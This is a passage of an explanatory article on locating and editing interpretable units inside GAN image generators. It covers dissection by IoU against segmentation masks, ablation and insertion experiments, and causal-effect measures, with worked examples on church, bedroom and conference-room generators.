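# Finding and editing semantic units in generative adversarial networks by ablation and clustering

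## How a GAN generator builds an image, and what a unit is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them, the generator, can turn random numbers into images resembling a collection of real photographs. The generator first represents an image as a stack of small grids of numbers. Some of these grids correspond to things people can name, such as a tree, a pair of eyes or the contrast of the whole picture, and changing the numbers in them can change the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, matched such grids to labelled objects. Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, grouped them without labels, for artists.

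Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the training method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). The generator *G* takes a latent vector *z*, which is a list of random numbers, and produces an image *G(z)*. A second network, the discriminator *D*, takes either a real photograph or a generated image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. One kind of training step adjusts the discriminator so that its estimates improve, and another adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, write the objective as a sum *V* of two averages, one over real photographs *x* and one over latent vectors *z*:

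$$V = \operatorname{mean}_{x} \log D(x) \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_{z} \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

The first term grows when real photographs get high scores, and the second grows when generated images get low scores. Training the discriminator increases the sum and training the generator decreases it, which is why *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats the simplest version as a zero-sum game. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator gives every image a score of 0.5. In practice, training is unstable, and a common failure is mode collapse, where many latent vectors produce the same output.

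The training photographs have no object labels, so neither network is taught what a tree or a window is. If a part of the generator corresponds to trees, that is a by-product of learning to make convincing scenes. The discriminator is not used after training, and all the edits described here take place in the generator.

Diffusion models, which form a picture by removing noise step by step, now make most generated images. However, De Mitri and colleagues say that GANs have a latent space rich in semantic information, but that their quality falls quickly when training images are scarce.

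### From latent vector to picture

The Progressive GAN, a design from the chip company NVIDIA, is a convenient one to follow, because Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, list every layer of it. Its latent vector holds 512 numbers. The first layer turns them into 512 grids of 4 by 4 cells. Each grid is a *feature map*, and the channel that produces it is a *unit*. (Some papers say feature, filter or neuron for the same thing.)

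A convolutional layer then computes 512 new feature maps from the 512 old ones. To fill one cell of its map, a unit takes the cell at the same position and its eight neighbours in every old map, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the results plus a constant. Each unit therefore has nine weights for each of the 512 old maps, or 4,608 in total. An activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2.

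A unit applies the same weights at every position, so it performs the same function across the whole image, and the high values in its map show where it is active. Each unit also feeds every unit in the next layer, so removing one takes away one of the 512 inputs to each of those units, and the other 511 may compensate.

After every second convolution, the generator doubles the resolution by copying each cell into a 2×2 block. The feature maps grow from 4×4 to 1024×1024, while their number falls from 512 to 16. The last layer combines those 16 maps, cell by cell, into the red, green and blue channels of the image. In a smaller version that makes 256×256 images, one cell of an 8×8 feature map corresponds to a 32×32 block of pixels, although later convolutions spread its influence somewhat further.

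Splitting the generator in two at a chosen layer, as Bau and colleagues do, is useful for editing. The first part, *h*, maps the latent vector to all of that layer's feature maps, **r** = *h*(**z**). The second part, *f*, maps these to the image, **x** = *f*(**r**). Editing means changing some of the values in **r** and then running *f* on the result, without changing *h* or *f*.

In an image classifier, a unit that is active on lamp shades responds to an existing picture, whereas in a generator the unit is active before the picture exists. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore describe such a generator unit as part of the computation that renders the lamp shade. But a unit can be active wherever lamp shades appear and still contribute little to them, so matching its activity to lamp shades and intervening on the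 unit provide separate kinds of evidence.

### Three generators and their differences

Most of the experiments use one of three architectures, and a few details of each affect what an edit does.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced the DCGAN, the oldest of these generators. It turns 100 random numbers into a 64×64 image through four convolutions that each enlarge the grid. Its hidden layers use ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative value into zero. Zero is therefore the lowest value a feature map can hold, and setting a unit to zero gives the next layer exactly what an inactive unit would give it. The Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2 let weakened negative values through, so their feature maps can also hold values below zero. The DCGAN is small, but researchers still use it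 for this work. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) calculates what each unit in a face-generating DCGAN contributes to each pixel of 32 images.

The Progressive GAN adds *pixelwise normalisation*. After each 3×3 convolution, the generator takes the values of all *N* units at one position and divides them by their root mean square:

$$b_{x,y} = \frac{a_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}(a^j_{x,y})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

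Here *a* is the list of values before the step, *b* the list after it, and *ε* a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Karras and colleagues added the step to stop signals from growing out of control during training. It holds the overall strength at each position constant, so strengthening one unit before the step has less effect than intended and also weakens the other units at that position.

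StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, works differently from the first layer on. Its convolutions start from a fixed grid that is the same for every image. The latent vector goes through a separate mapping network, and the result supplies each convolution with one number per incoming feature map, called a style. The style *s<sub>i</sub>* multiplies all the weights that read map *i*:

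$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

where *j* stands for the output map and *k* for the position within the 3×3 window. This has the same effect as multiplying the feature map itself. StyleGAN2 thus scales its own units anew for each image, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and a person who scales a unit by hand is using a control that the network already has. A further step, demodulation, divides the weights for each output map by the square root of the sum of their squares, to bring the expected strength of the output back to a standard level. Demodulation depends on the weights and styles, not on what the feature maps actually contain, so it does not correct for a change that someone makes directly to a map.

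StyleGAN2 also produces colour at every resolution, then enlarges these partial images and adds them together. An edit at a coarse resolution can therefore affect the final picture through the colour output at that resolution as well as through the finer layers. StyleGAN2 takes in random noise at many layers, so comparing an image before and after an edit requires keeping both the noise and the latent vector fixed. Otherwise, some of the difference will not come from the edit.

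Layer numbers are not comparable across models or papers. In the Progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues analysed in 2020, layer 4 has 8×8 feature maps and layer 5 has 16×16. Broad and colleagues number StyleGAN2 so that layers 1 and 2 have 8×8 maps, layer 4 has 16×16 and layer 5 has 32×32. They place a cluster of eye units in layer 5 in their text, but in layer 6 in the caption of the corresponding figure. Feature-map resolution is a safer basis for comparison, though it is still a poor indication of how much of the image two differently trained networks have formed by that point.

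### Ablation, scaling and insertion

The table shows a toy layer with three units on a 2 by 2 grid. Unit A corresponds to trees, unit B to walls and unit C to doors. A slash separates the top row of each feature map from the bottom row, and every operation starts from the original values.

| Operation | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 5 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 4 3 | 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Ablate A everywhere | **0 0 / 0 0** | 0 1 / 4 3 | 0 0 / 1 0 |
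| Ablate A in the left column only | **0** 5 / **0** 1 | 0 1 / 4 3 | 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Scale B by 2 | 6 5 / 0 1 | **0 2 / 8 6** | 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Insert C at bottom right with the value 7 | 6 5 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 4 3 | 0 0 / 1 **7** |

*Ablation* sets a unit's feature map to zero, everywhere or in a chosen region. *Scaling* multiplies the map by a constant, and ablation is the case where the constant is zero. *Insertion* sets the map to a fixed high value at chosen positions. In each case the rest of the generator runs unchanged, without retraining.

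Scaling keeps the pattern of the map, and cells at zero stay at zero, so scaling unit C could strengthen the faint door at bottom left but could not create one at bottom right. Insertion could create one there, provided that the later layers still turn the inserted value into a door. The fixed value has to be one that the unit normally takes when it helps produce the object. Bau and colleagues used the unit's average value at places where the object is present, and in their 2020 paper they used the level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions.

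The constant in scaling can also be negative, which turns high values into low ones. Broad and colleagues used factors from −1 to 5 on a face generator. They call this operation multiplication and use "scaling" for resizing the feature map as if it were an image, which moves the activity to other cells.

### Measuring the result

Checking ten thousand images by eye to see whether an edit removed the trees is impractical, so researchers use a *segmentation model*, a separate network that labels every pixel with an object, a part or a material. The one in *GAN Dissection* was trained on ADE20K, a labelled collection of scenes, and can label 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Researchers count the "tree" pixels before and after an edit to measure how much of the trees it removed.

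*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how well two regions match. It is the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit is active over 40 pixels, the trees cover 60, and 25 pixels belong to both, the two regions together cover 75 pixels and the IoU is 25/75, or about 0.33. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. Scores for single units tend to be modest, and Bau and colleagues describe a dining-table unit's score of 0.34 as high.

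By the same measure, the segmentation model itself reaches a mean IoU against human labels of only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, according to the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues. A unit's low score can therefore result from the segmentation model's errors as well as from a poor match.

The *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID) measures whether the images still look like real ones. It passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through the image classifier InceptionV3 and measures how far apart the two sets are in the classifier's internal features. A lower score is better. On faces at 1024×1024, the original StyleGAN scored 4.40 and the full StyleGAN2 scored 2.84. FID describes a whole set of images, and it cannot show whether an edit did what was intended, because an edit that changed nothing would leave the score unchanged. Karras and colleagues also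 show generators with identical FID but plainly different image quality, and suggest that the classifier gives too much weight to texture and too little to shape.

### The task in four steps

The method is to find candidate units, group them, change them and check the result. Grouping matters because several units often have the same function (*redundancy*), and Broad and colleagues report that changing one alone usually has no meaningful effect.

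An early experiment by Radford and colleagues has all four steps. They wanted a DCGAN trained on bedrooms to stop drawing windows. They drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated images, then fitted a logistic regression to predict, from the activity in one of the last layers, whether a position lay inside a box. They grouped the 200 feature maps that had positive weights. They then generated bedrooms from the same random inputs, with those maps intact and with them removed at every position. Removing the maps made most of the windows disappear, and other objects took their place. The experiment relied on hand-drawn boxes for a single kind of object, and they judged the results by comparing pictures by eye.

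## Finding units that match a named object

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Network Dissection* to find which concept, if any, each unit of a trained image classifier matched. They assembled Broden, a collection of photographs labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and ran the photographs through the classifier. For each unit, they marked the positions where its activity was in the top 0.5%, then compared the marked regions with the labelled regions for 1,197 concepts. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. To test whether it makes sense to examine single units, they replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, which hold the same information and allow the same classifications. The number of different concepts with a match fell by 80%, so training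 had tied concepts to single units more than to arbitrary mixtures.

To find units that match a named object, Bau and colleagues (2018) ran a segmentation model on generated images and compared the resulting labels with the feature maps that had produced those images. They called this step *dissection*. They labelled generated images because a generator takes no photographs as input, so labelled photographs cannot show what its units match.

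### The procedure

1. Generate images from random latent vectors and record the feature maps of one layer for each image. Bau and colleagues measured IoU over 1,000 images and used a separate set to choose the thresholds in step 4.
2. Run the segmentation model on every image. For each concept, this gives a mask, which is a grid with a 1 at every pixel where the concept is present and a 0 elsewhere.
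3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, so that an 8×8 map covers all 256×256 pixels.
4. Choose a threshold for the unit and mark the pixels where its enlarged map is above the threshold.
5. Compute the IoU between the marked region and the mask of every concept.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the score is high enough to count as a match.

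The segmentation model has labels for few parts of objects, so Bau and colleagues drew a box around each object and treated its top, bottom, left and right halves as four more concepts. A unit labelled "sofa-t" matches the top halves of sofas.

Written as a formula, the score of unit *u* for concept *c* is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\bigl|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\bigl|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\bigr|}$$

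Here *r<sub>u</sub>*<sup>↑</sup> is the enlarged feature map, *t<sub>u,c</sub>* is the threshold and *s<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the mask of the concept in image *x*. The symbol ∧ keeps the pixels in both regions, ∨ keeps those in at least one, the bars count pixels, and 𝔼<sub>z</sub> is the average over images from random latent vectors.

The table works through an image of only 16 pixels, with a threshold of 4.

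| Row | Enlarged feature map | Above 4 | Labelled "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 2 9 7 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 3 8 6 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 2 5 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |

Five pixels are above the threshold and five have the label. Four pixels are in both regions and six are in at least one, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. The formula averages the overlap and the union over all images before dividing, so activity above the threshold in images without trees also lowers the unit's score. If the unit were above the threshold at two pixels in a second image with no trees, the total union would grow to eight pixels and the combined score would fall to 4/8, or 0.50.

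### Choosing the threshold

The score depends heavily on the threshold, and the rule for setting it changed between 2018 and 2020. The 2018 rule picks a separate threshold for every pair of unit and concept:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_{t} \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

*I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is above the threshold at a pixel helps in guessing whether that pixel has the label. *H* is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two facts together. The ratio is 1 if each fact fully determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. In the 16-pixel example, the rule selects 4 of these three thresholds because it gives the highest ratio, 0.26. A threshold of 7 marks only two of the five tree pixels and gives 0.20, while a threshold of 0 marks ten pixels, half of them wrongly, and gives 0.17.

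In 2020, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a single threshold for all concepts, set at the level that the unit exceeds at 1% of positions over all images. This is simpler, and they could apply it in the same way to a classifier and a generator, but it limits the possible scores. If a unit marks 1% of all pixels and a concept covers 10% of them, the overlap is at most 1% and the union at least 10%, so the unit cannot score above 0.10 even if it is active only on that concept. This limit puts large surfaces such as walls and floors at a disadvantage, and it means that scores from the two papers are not comparable.

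The criteria for a match also differ. In 2018, a match required an IoU above 0.05 and agreement between the marked region and the mask on more than 75% of pixels. In 2020, it required only an IoU above 0.04.

Suppose a unit is active on a random tenth of the pixels and an unrelated concept covers a tenth of them. They overlap on 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053 and 82% agreement, enough to pass the 2018 test. If both covered only 1% of the pixels, the IoU by chance would be 0.005. A score slightly above 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that a unit matches a ceiling, which fills much of a room, but much better evidence that it matches a small object such as a dome. Under the 2020 rule an unrelated unit cannot score above 0.01, so the 2020 minimum, though lower, is stricter for large concepts.

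### What the units match

In the best example from 2018, unit 65 in layer 3 of a generator trained on dining rooms matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables in the images where it is most active vary in colour, material, shape, viewing angle and the amount of clutter on them, so the unit is evidently not tied to one pattern of pixels. Unit 37 in layer 4 of a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

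Bau and colleagues found that 31 of the 512 units in the dining-room layer matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 in the living-room layer matched sofas. Dissection labels units one at a time, so it does not show whether the 65 sofa units all perform the same function or each perform part of it.

The matched concepts depend on what the generator learned to produce. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the 2018 paper, counts the different concepts matched by at least one unit in layer 4 of four generators.

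| Training images | Objects | Parts | Materials | Example units, with IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference rooms | 12 | 27 | 4 | table 0.30, lower half of a person 0.21, seat 0.13 |
| Dining rooms | 10 | 29 | 2 | table 0.31, left half of a chandelier 0.21 |
| Kitchens | 6 | 34 | 2 | lower half of a cabinet 0.15, upper half of a stove 0.12 |
| Churches | 7 | 13 | 2 | tree 0.32, grass 0.25, dome 0.07 |

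The conference-room generator has separate units for a person's head and body, and the kitchen generator has units for the legs of tall stools. On their project page, Bau and colleagues also list units from layer 4 of a church generator, including unit 365 for trees, unit 43 for domes, unit 14 for grass and unit 276 for towers. These numbers apply only to that trained network, and the same units in another generator could match any object or none.

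### Where in the generator the matches are

The living-room generator has 14 internal convolutional layers. Bau and colleagues report the number of matching units for four of them. The last column shows that number as a share of all units in the layer.

| Layer | Units | Object units | Part units | Material units | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
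| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

In layer 1, close to the latent vector, the only two matches are with the upper halves of ceilings, with scores of 0.10 and 0.07. Ceilings are nearly always at the top of the picture, so a unit that is merely more active near the top could get such a score. Units that match objects are common in layers 4 to 7, and the object concepts are most varied in layers 4 to 6.

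Bau and colleagues describe layers 10 and beyond as matching materials, edges and colours. The counts for layer 10 only partly support this. Object units still outnumber material units there by 19 to 11, but materials account for 29% of the matches, compared with 4% in layer 4. The 2018 vocabulary had no labels for edges or colours, so that part of the description must come from looking at the images.

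The 2020 experiment used a kitchen generator, the stricter threshold and a larger vocabulary of 1,825 concepts, which now included colours. A middle layer, layer 5, again matched the largest number of distinct objects and parts. Bau and colleagues counted 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units in that layer with an IoU above 4%. In the classifier they also dissected, the last convolutional layer matched the most objects. This difference makes sense because a classifier works from pixels towards a label for the whole scene, while a generator has to determine what is in the scene early enough for later layers to turn it into pixels.

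Bau and colleagues point out that the generator, unlike the classifier, matches more parts than whole objects. This may partly reflect the segmentation vocabulary, which had 1,452 parts and only 335 objects. The classifier had the same vocabulary and still matched more objects than parts, so the contrast between the two networks is better supported than the ratio of parts to objects in either one.

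In 2018, Bau and colleagues dissected a bedroom generator at several stages of training and found that the number of object units, the number of different objects they matched and the average IoU all rose as training went on.

### Comparing designs of generator

Dissection can also compare networks that differ in one design choice. Bau and colleagues compared three generators of bedroom images from the Progressive GAN project. The first was a baseline. The second added minibatch statistics, which give the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ, making it easier to catch a generator that produces near-copies. The third added pixelwise normalisation as well. Image quality here means the sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD), another measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, where lower is better.

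| Generator | Object units | Part units | Material units | All matching units | Different concepts | SWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74 | 84 | 9 | 167 | 24 | 7.60 |
| With minibatch statistics | 55 | 128 | 6 | 189 | 34 | 6.48 |
| With pixelwise normalisation too | 82 | 128 | 16 | 226 | 33 | 4.01 |

Minibatch statistics raised the number of different concepts from 24 to 34. Pixelwise normalisation added almost no new concepts, but it raised the number of matching units from 189 to 226. The number of matching units rose each time the images improved.

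The table shows mixed results. The number of units matching whole objects fell from 74 to 55 when minibatch statistics were added, and the best score of any bed unit fell from 0.18 to 0.11 before rising to 0.29 in the third generator. Three networks are also too few to establish a general link between image quality and matching units.

The segmentation model also makes more mistakes on distorted images, because it was trained on real photographs. Bau and colleagues saw this in an older bedroom generator, where some units appeared to match "sky", "ground" and "building". Those labels disappeared when the researchers left out the units that were most active on unrealistic images. In the table, the baseline generator's matches include the lower half of snow, which is hard to explain in a bedroom. Poor images can produce false matches like this one, but they can also cause real matches to be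 missed if the segmentation model fails to recognise a badly drawn bed. It is therefore unclear whether correcting for these errors would widen or narrow the differences between the three generators.

### Checking the labels against people

To test the labels, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Each worker saw the images where a unit was most active, with the active patches highlighted, and wrote one or two words. Between five and nine workers described each unit. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word.

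Dissection gave 154 of these 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. In 104 cases, the label was the same word that people had used, and most of the others were near misses, such as "curtain" where people wrote "window". A second group of workers judged 149 of the 154 labels to be accurate.

People had seen only the 20 images with the highest activity, while dissection used 1,000. In one of the five failures, people called a unit a sofa unit because it was mostly active on sofas in those 20 images, but over the larger sample it was active on ceilings far more often. Dissection arguably described this unit better, and looking only at the most active images, a common way to inspect a unit, would have been misleading.

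The test covers only units that people described consistently. *On the Units of GANs* reports 245 matching units for layer 4 of a living-room generator. If that is the same network, dissection labeled about 90 units that people did not agree on a word for, and the result of 149 out of 154 does not measure the accuracy of those labels.

### Limits of the vocabulary

Dissection gave no confident label to the other 47 units that people could describe. One was active on the white stripes at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. People noticed this easily, but the segmentation model has no label for such stripes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges the same limit for classifiers, where a unit that matches a concept missing from the labelled data will score poorly, however clear its function.

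*CoSy* (2024), a paper on testing explanations of units, points out that each unit also gets only one label. If a unit has two functions, the label leaves one out. For example, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show a classifier unit that is active on both horses and dogs, so neither animal's name describes it fully. When the vocabulary lacks the right term, a unit can also get a wrong label rather than no label. People described another classifier unit as responding to horizontal lines, but its automatic label was "crosswalk".

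The vocabulary limits editing because it covers only objects, parts, materials and colours in everyday scenes. It has no labels for the contrast of a whole picture or the properties of an abstract image, so finding units for those requires either another set of labels or a method that groups units without labels.

### What a match leaves open

Even the best scores are low. At 0.34, the two regions overlap in about a third of their combined area, and many units counted as matches score far lower. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the same objection to the original work on classifiers, where the best examples reach only about 0.30, few units score above 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Ten example units from a classifier on the project page of Bau, Zhou and colleagues score between 0.09 and 0.29, so the generator scores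 are not unusually low for the method.

A unit can score low for reasons that have little to do with its function. The segmentation model makes errors, and an 8×8 feature map is too coarse to follow the outline of a sofa closely. If 65 units together produce sofas, each may cover only part of a sofa, while the method compares it with the whole. But a low score can also mean that the unit is only loosely connected to the concept, and the IoU alone does not distinguish these cases.

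Unit 314 of the 2020 kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows, shows the difficulty. Bau and colleagues tested how well its activity predicted large windows in the finished picture. They recorded the highest value in the unit's feature map for 800 images in which windows covered more than 5% of the area and 800 in which they did not. On average, this peak was clearly higher in the images with large windows. Predicting a large window whenever the peak was above 8.03 gave 78.2% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

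Yet the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 was inactive. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can produce windows too. Switching off unit 314 would therefore leave many kitchen windows in place, even though the unit's label is correct.

The label also does not prove that unit 314 contributes to the windows that appear when it is active. The same is true of classifiers, according to the 2023 critique, because matching does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. In a generator, this is straightforward to test by forcing the units off and on and counting how many window pixels disappear or appear. Bau and colleagues call this difference the average causal effect.

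## Switching units off and on to test what they cause

To measure the average causal effect (ACE) of a set of units, Bau and colleagues generate the same image twice, once with the units ablated and once with them inserted. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the two images comes from the values forced on those units.

### Measuring the effect

Let *U* be the chosen units and *P* the positions where their values change. Everything else in the layer is **r**<sub>rest</sub>, and *f* is the part of the generator that turns the layer into an image. The two versions are

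$$\mathbf{x}_a = f(\mathbf{0},\, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i = f(\mathbf{k},\, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}})$$

Here **x**<sub>a</sub> is the image after ablation and **x**<sub>i</sub> the image after insertion, and **k** contains one fixed value for each unit. The segmentation model labels both images. The average causal effect of the units on an object class *c* is then

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\,[s_c(\mathbf{x}_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\,[s_c(\mathbf{x}_a)]$$

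where *s<sub>c</sub>* is again the object's mask and 𝔼 now averages over positions as well as images.

Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the area, but 30% when the units are on and 5% when they are off. The ACE is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. Bau and colleagues then divide this by the normal coverage, which gives 25/10 = 2.5 and puts rare and common objects on the same scale. If doors normally cover 1% of the area, but 3% when a set of door units is on and 0.5% when it is off, the difference is only 2.5 points, but the normalised score is again 2.5.

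The ACE combines the effects of inserting and ablating units. In the tree example, insertion accounts for 20 of the 25 points and ablation for 5. Another set of units might give 25% when on and 0% when off. It would have the same ACE, but ablating it would remove every tree. When Bau and colleagues ablate units to remove an object, they report the share of the object's pixels that disappears, which would be 50% for the first set and 100% for the second.

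The score also measures only the effect on the target object, so a set of units that removed the trees together with half the church could still score well. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, describes another method that tests whether part of a generator controls one feature independently of the others. The method changes the generator's internal variables, for instance to find out whether a face generator encodes the eyes separately from the rest of the face.

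### Choosing the value to insert

In the 2018 method, each value in **k** is a unit's average over the places where the object is present, so the same unit has different values for doors and trees. A door may fill only part of a feature-map cell, so Bau and colleagues weight each cell by the share that the door covers. If a unit has the value 6 in a cell that a door fills, 4 in a cell that a door half fills and 1 in a cell with no door, its value in **k** for doors is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 5.3.

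This value is the same at every position, however large or small the other values there are. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a diffusion model, where the task was to make an object appear only in a chosen quarter of the picture. No single strength worked well for all objects, so the paper scales the strength at each position in proportion to the overall size of the model's internal values there.

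### Finding the right set of units

Testing units one at a time can miss ones that matter, because units can be redundant. Suppose units A and B can each produce a tree without the other. Ablating only one leaves the tree in place because the other still produces it. Each unit therefore appears to have no effect, although ablating both would remove the tree.

Testing every possible set is out of the question. A layer with 512 units has about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> different sets of 20, and at a million sets per second the test would last far longer than the age of the universe. Bau and colleagues therefore give each unit a *degree of intervention* α between 0 and 1, instead of placing it either in the set or outside it. At the chosen positions, the values of the layer become

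$$\text{partial ablation: } (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \text{partial insertion: } \alpha\,\mathbf{k} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r}$$

with a separate α for each unit. For a unit with the value 4 and an insertion value of 8, an α of 0.25 gives 3 under partial ablation and 5 under partial insertion. An α of 1 gives 0 and 8, the full intervention, and an α of 0 leaves the unit at 4 in both cases.

Because α can change by tiny amounts, *gradient descent* can search for good values. It calculates how the result would respond to a small change in each α and then moves all 512 of them slightly in the direction of improvement. The procedure is:

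1. Set the starting values from the IoU scores. The unit that best matches the object starts at 1, and a unit with a quarter of that IoU starts at 0.25.
2. Select images and positions. At half of the positions the object is present, so ablation could remove it. At the other half it is absent but appears if all units there take their values from **k**, so insertion could add it. Purely random positions would be uninformative for an object like a door, since most of them would fall on sky, grass or trees.
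3. Generate the partially ablated and partially inserted images, and use the segmentation model to measure how much of the object each contains.
4. Calculate the loss, which is the quantity to reduce. It is the negative of the causal effect plus a penalty on the size of the interventions:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_u \alpha_u^2}$$

5. Adjust every α to lower the loss, and move any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
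6. Repeat with new images and positions. At the end, rank the units by α and keep the top 20.

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a unit contributes nothing to the causal effect, reducing its α only lowers the penalty, so the search pushes that α towards zero. A useful unit keeps a high α because reducing it would weaken the effect.

Bau and colleagues added the penalty to find the smallest set of units that would have the intended effect, but this form of penalty does not favour small sets. One unit with an α of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two units with an α of 0.5 each have a penalty of only 0.71, so the search tends to spread the intervention over units that have the same function. This helps when removing an object, which requires finding all the units that can produce it. But it also means that the size of the final set comes from the cut-off of 20, which Bau and colleagues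 applied to every object and generator to make the results comparable.

### Removing trees from churches

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ablated larger and larger sets of tree units in layer 4 of a generator trained on photographs of churches. Ablating 20 of the layer's 512 units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 random images. The images had fewer and smaller trees. The buildings stayed the same, and they judged the images to be about as realistic as before.

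They had chosen these 20 units by IoU, without the optimisation. The result therefore shows, at least for trees, that units matching an object also help to produce it, which matching alone had left open. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must be able to produce trees as well.

In the 2018 experiments, Bau and colleagues compared this ranking with the ranking by α as they removed more and more units. The ranking by α has an advantage by design, because the search starts from the IoU scores and changes them to increase the causal effect. However, that effect includes adding trees as well as removing them, so the ranking is not designed purely for removal. The optimisation was evidently not essential for a large effect, since the 2020 paper used IoU alone for trees, doors and the painting tool.

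Removing 20 units had a stronger effect in the image classifier that Bau and colleagues tested in the same paper. Without the 20 most important of its 512 units for ski resorts, the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Keeping only those 20 left the accuracy at 77.7%. This suggests that generating trees depends on a larger share of the generator's layer than recognizing ski resorts does of the classifier's. The comparison is loose, because Bau and colleagues chose the classifier units by their individual effect on accuracy and the tree units by how well they matched trees, and because a loss of accuracy is not equivalent to a loss of pixels.

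The edited images showed walls and windows where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator computes parts of the scene that aren't visible in the picture, including parts of buildings behind trees. They take this as strong evidence that the generator has learned a structured model of scenes, not just patterns of visible pixels.

Another possible explanation is that the later layers fill the gap with a plausible wall based on the neighbouring cells, in which case there was no hidden wall before the edit. The ablation takes place in layer 4, where the feature maps have only 8×8 cells, and the later layers produce the fine detail. To distinguish the two explanations, one could check whether units that match buildings were already active at the tree's position before the ablation.

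### Objects that shrink but do not disappear

Some objects are much harder to remove than trees. In a generator trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues used the optimisation to find 20 units each for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs. They ablated one set at a time and measured what share of the object's pixels disappeared across 1,000 random images.

Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. The tables and chairs became smaller and less densely packed but rarely vanished.

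The same kind of object can also be easy to remove from one generator and hard to remove from another. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units in generators trained on five types of scene, choosing a new set for each generator. Windows were easiest to remove from conference rooms. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, the windows only became smaller or fewer, or a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced them. Such a replacement counts as a successful removal if removal is measured by counting window pixels.

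Bau and colleagues suggest that how hard an object is to remove depends on how optional it is in the scenes the generator has learned to produce. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, while people are optional. They also point out that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so nearly all the training photographs would show a room that has one.

They proposed this as a hypothesis but did not test it. A simpler explanation is the fixed limit of 20 units. In the dining-room generator, 31 units of one layer matched tables or parts of tables. If the conference-room generator has a similar number, ablating 20 leaves several that can still produce a table. Both explanations could be correct, because an object that appears in almost every training photograph may also end up with more units.

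Ablating more units would show whether the tables eventually disappear. A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to train two generators, one on bedroom photographs that all have windows and one on bedroom photographs where half do, and compare how easily the windows can be removed.

### Inserting doors

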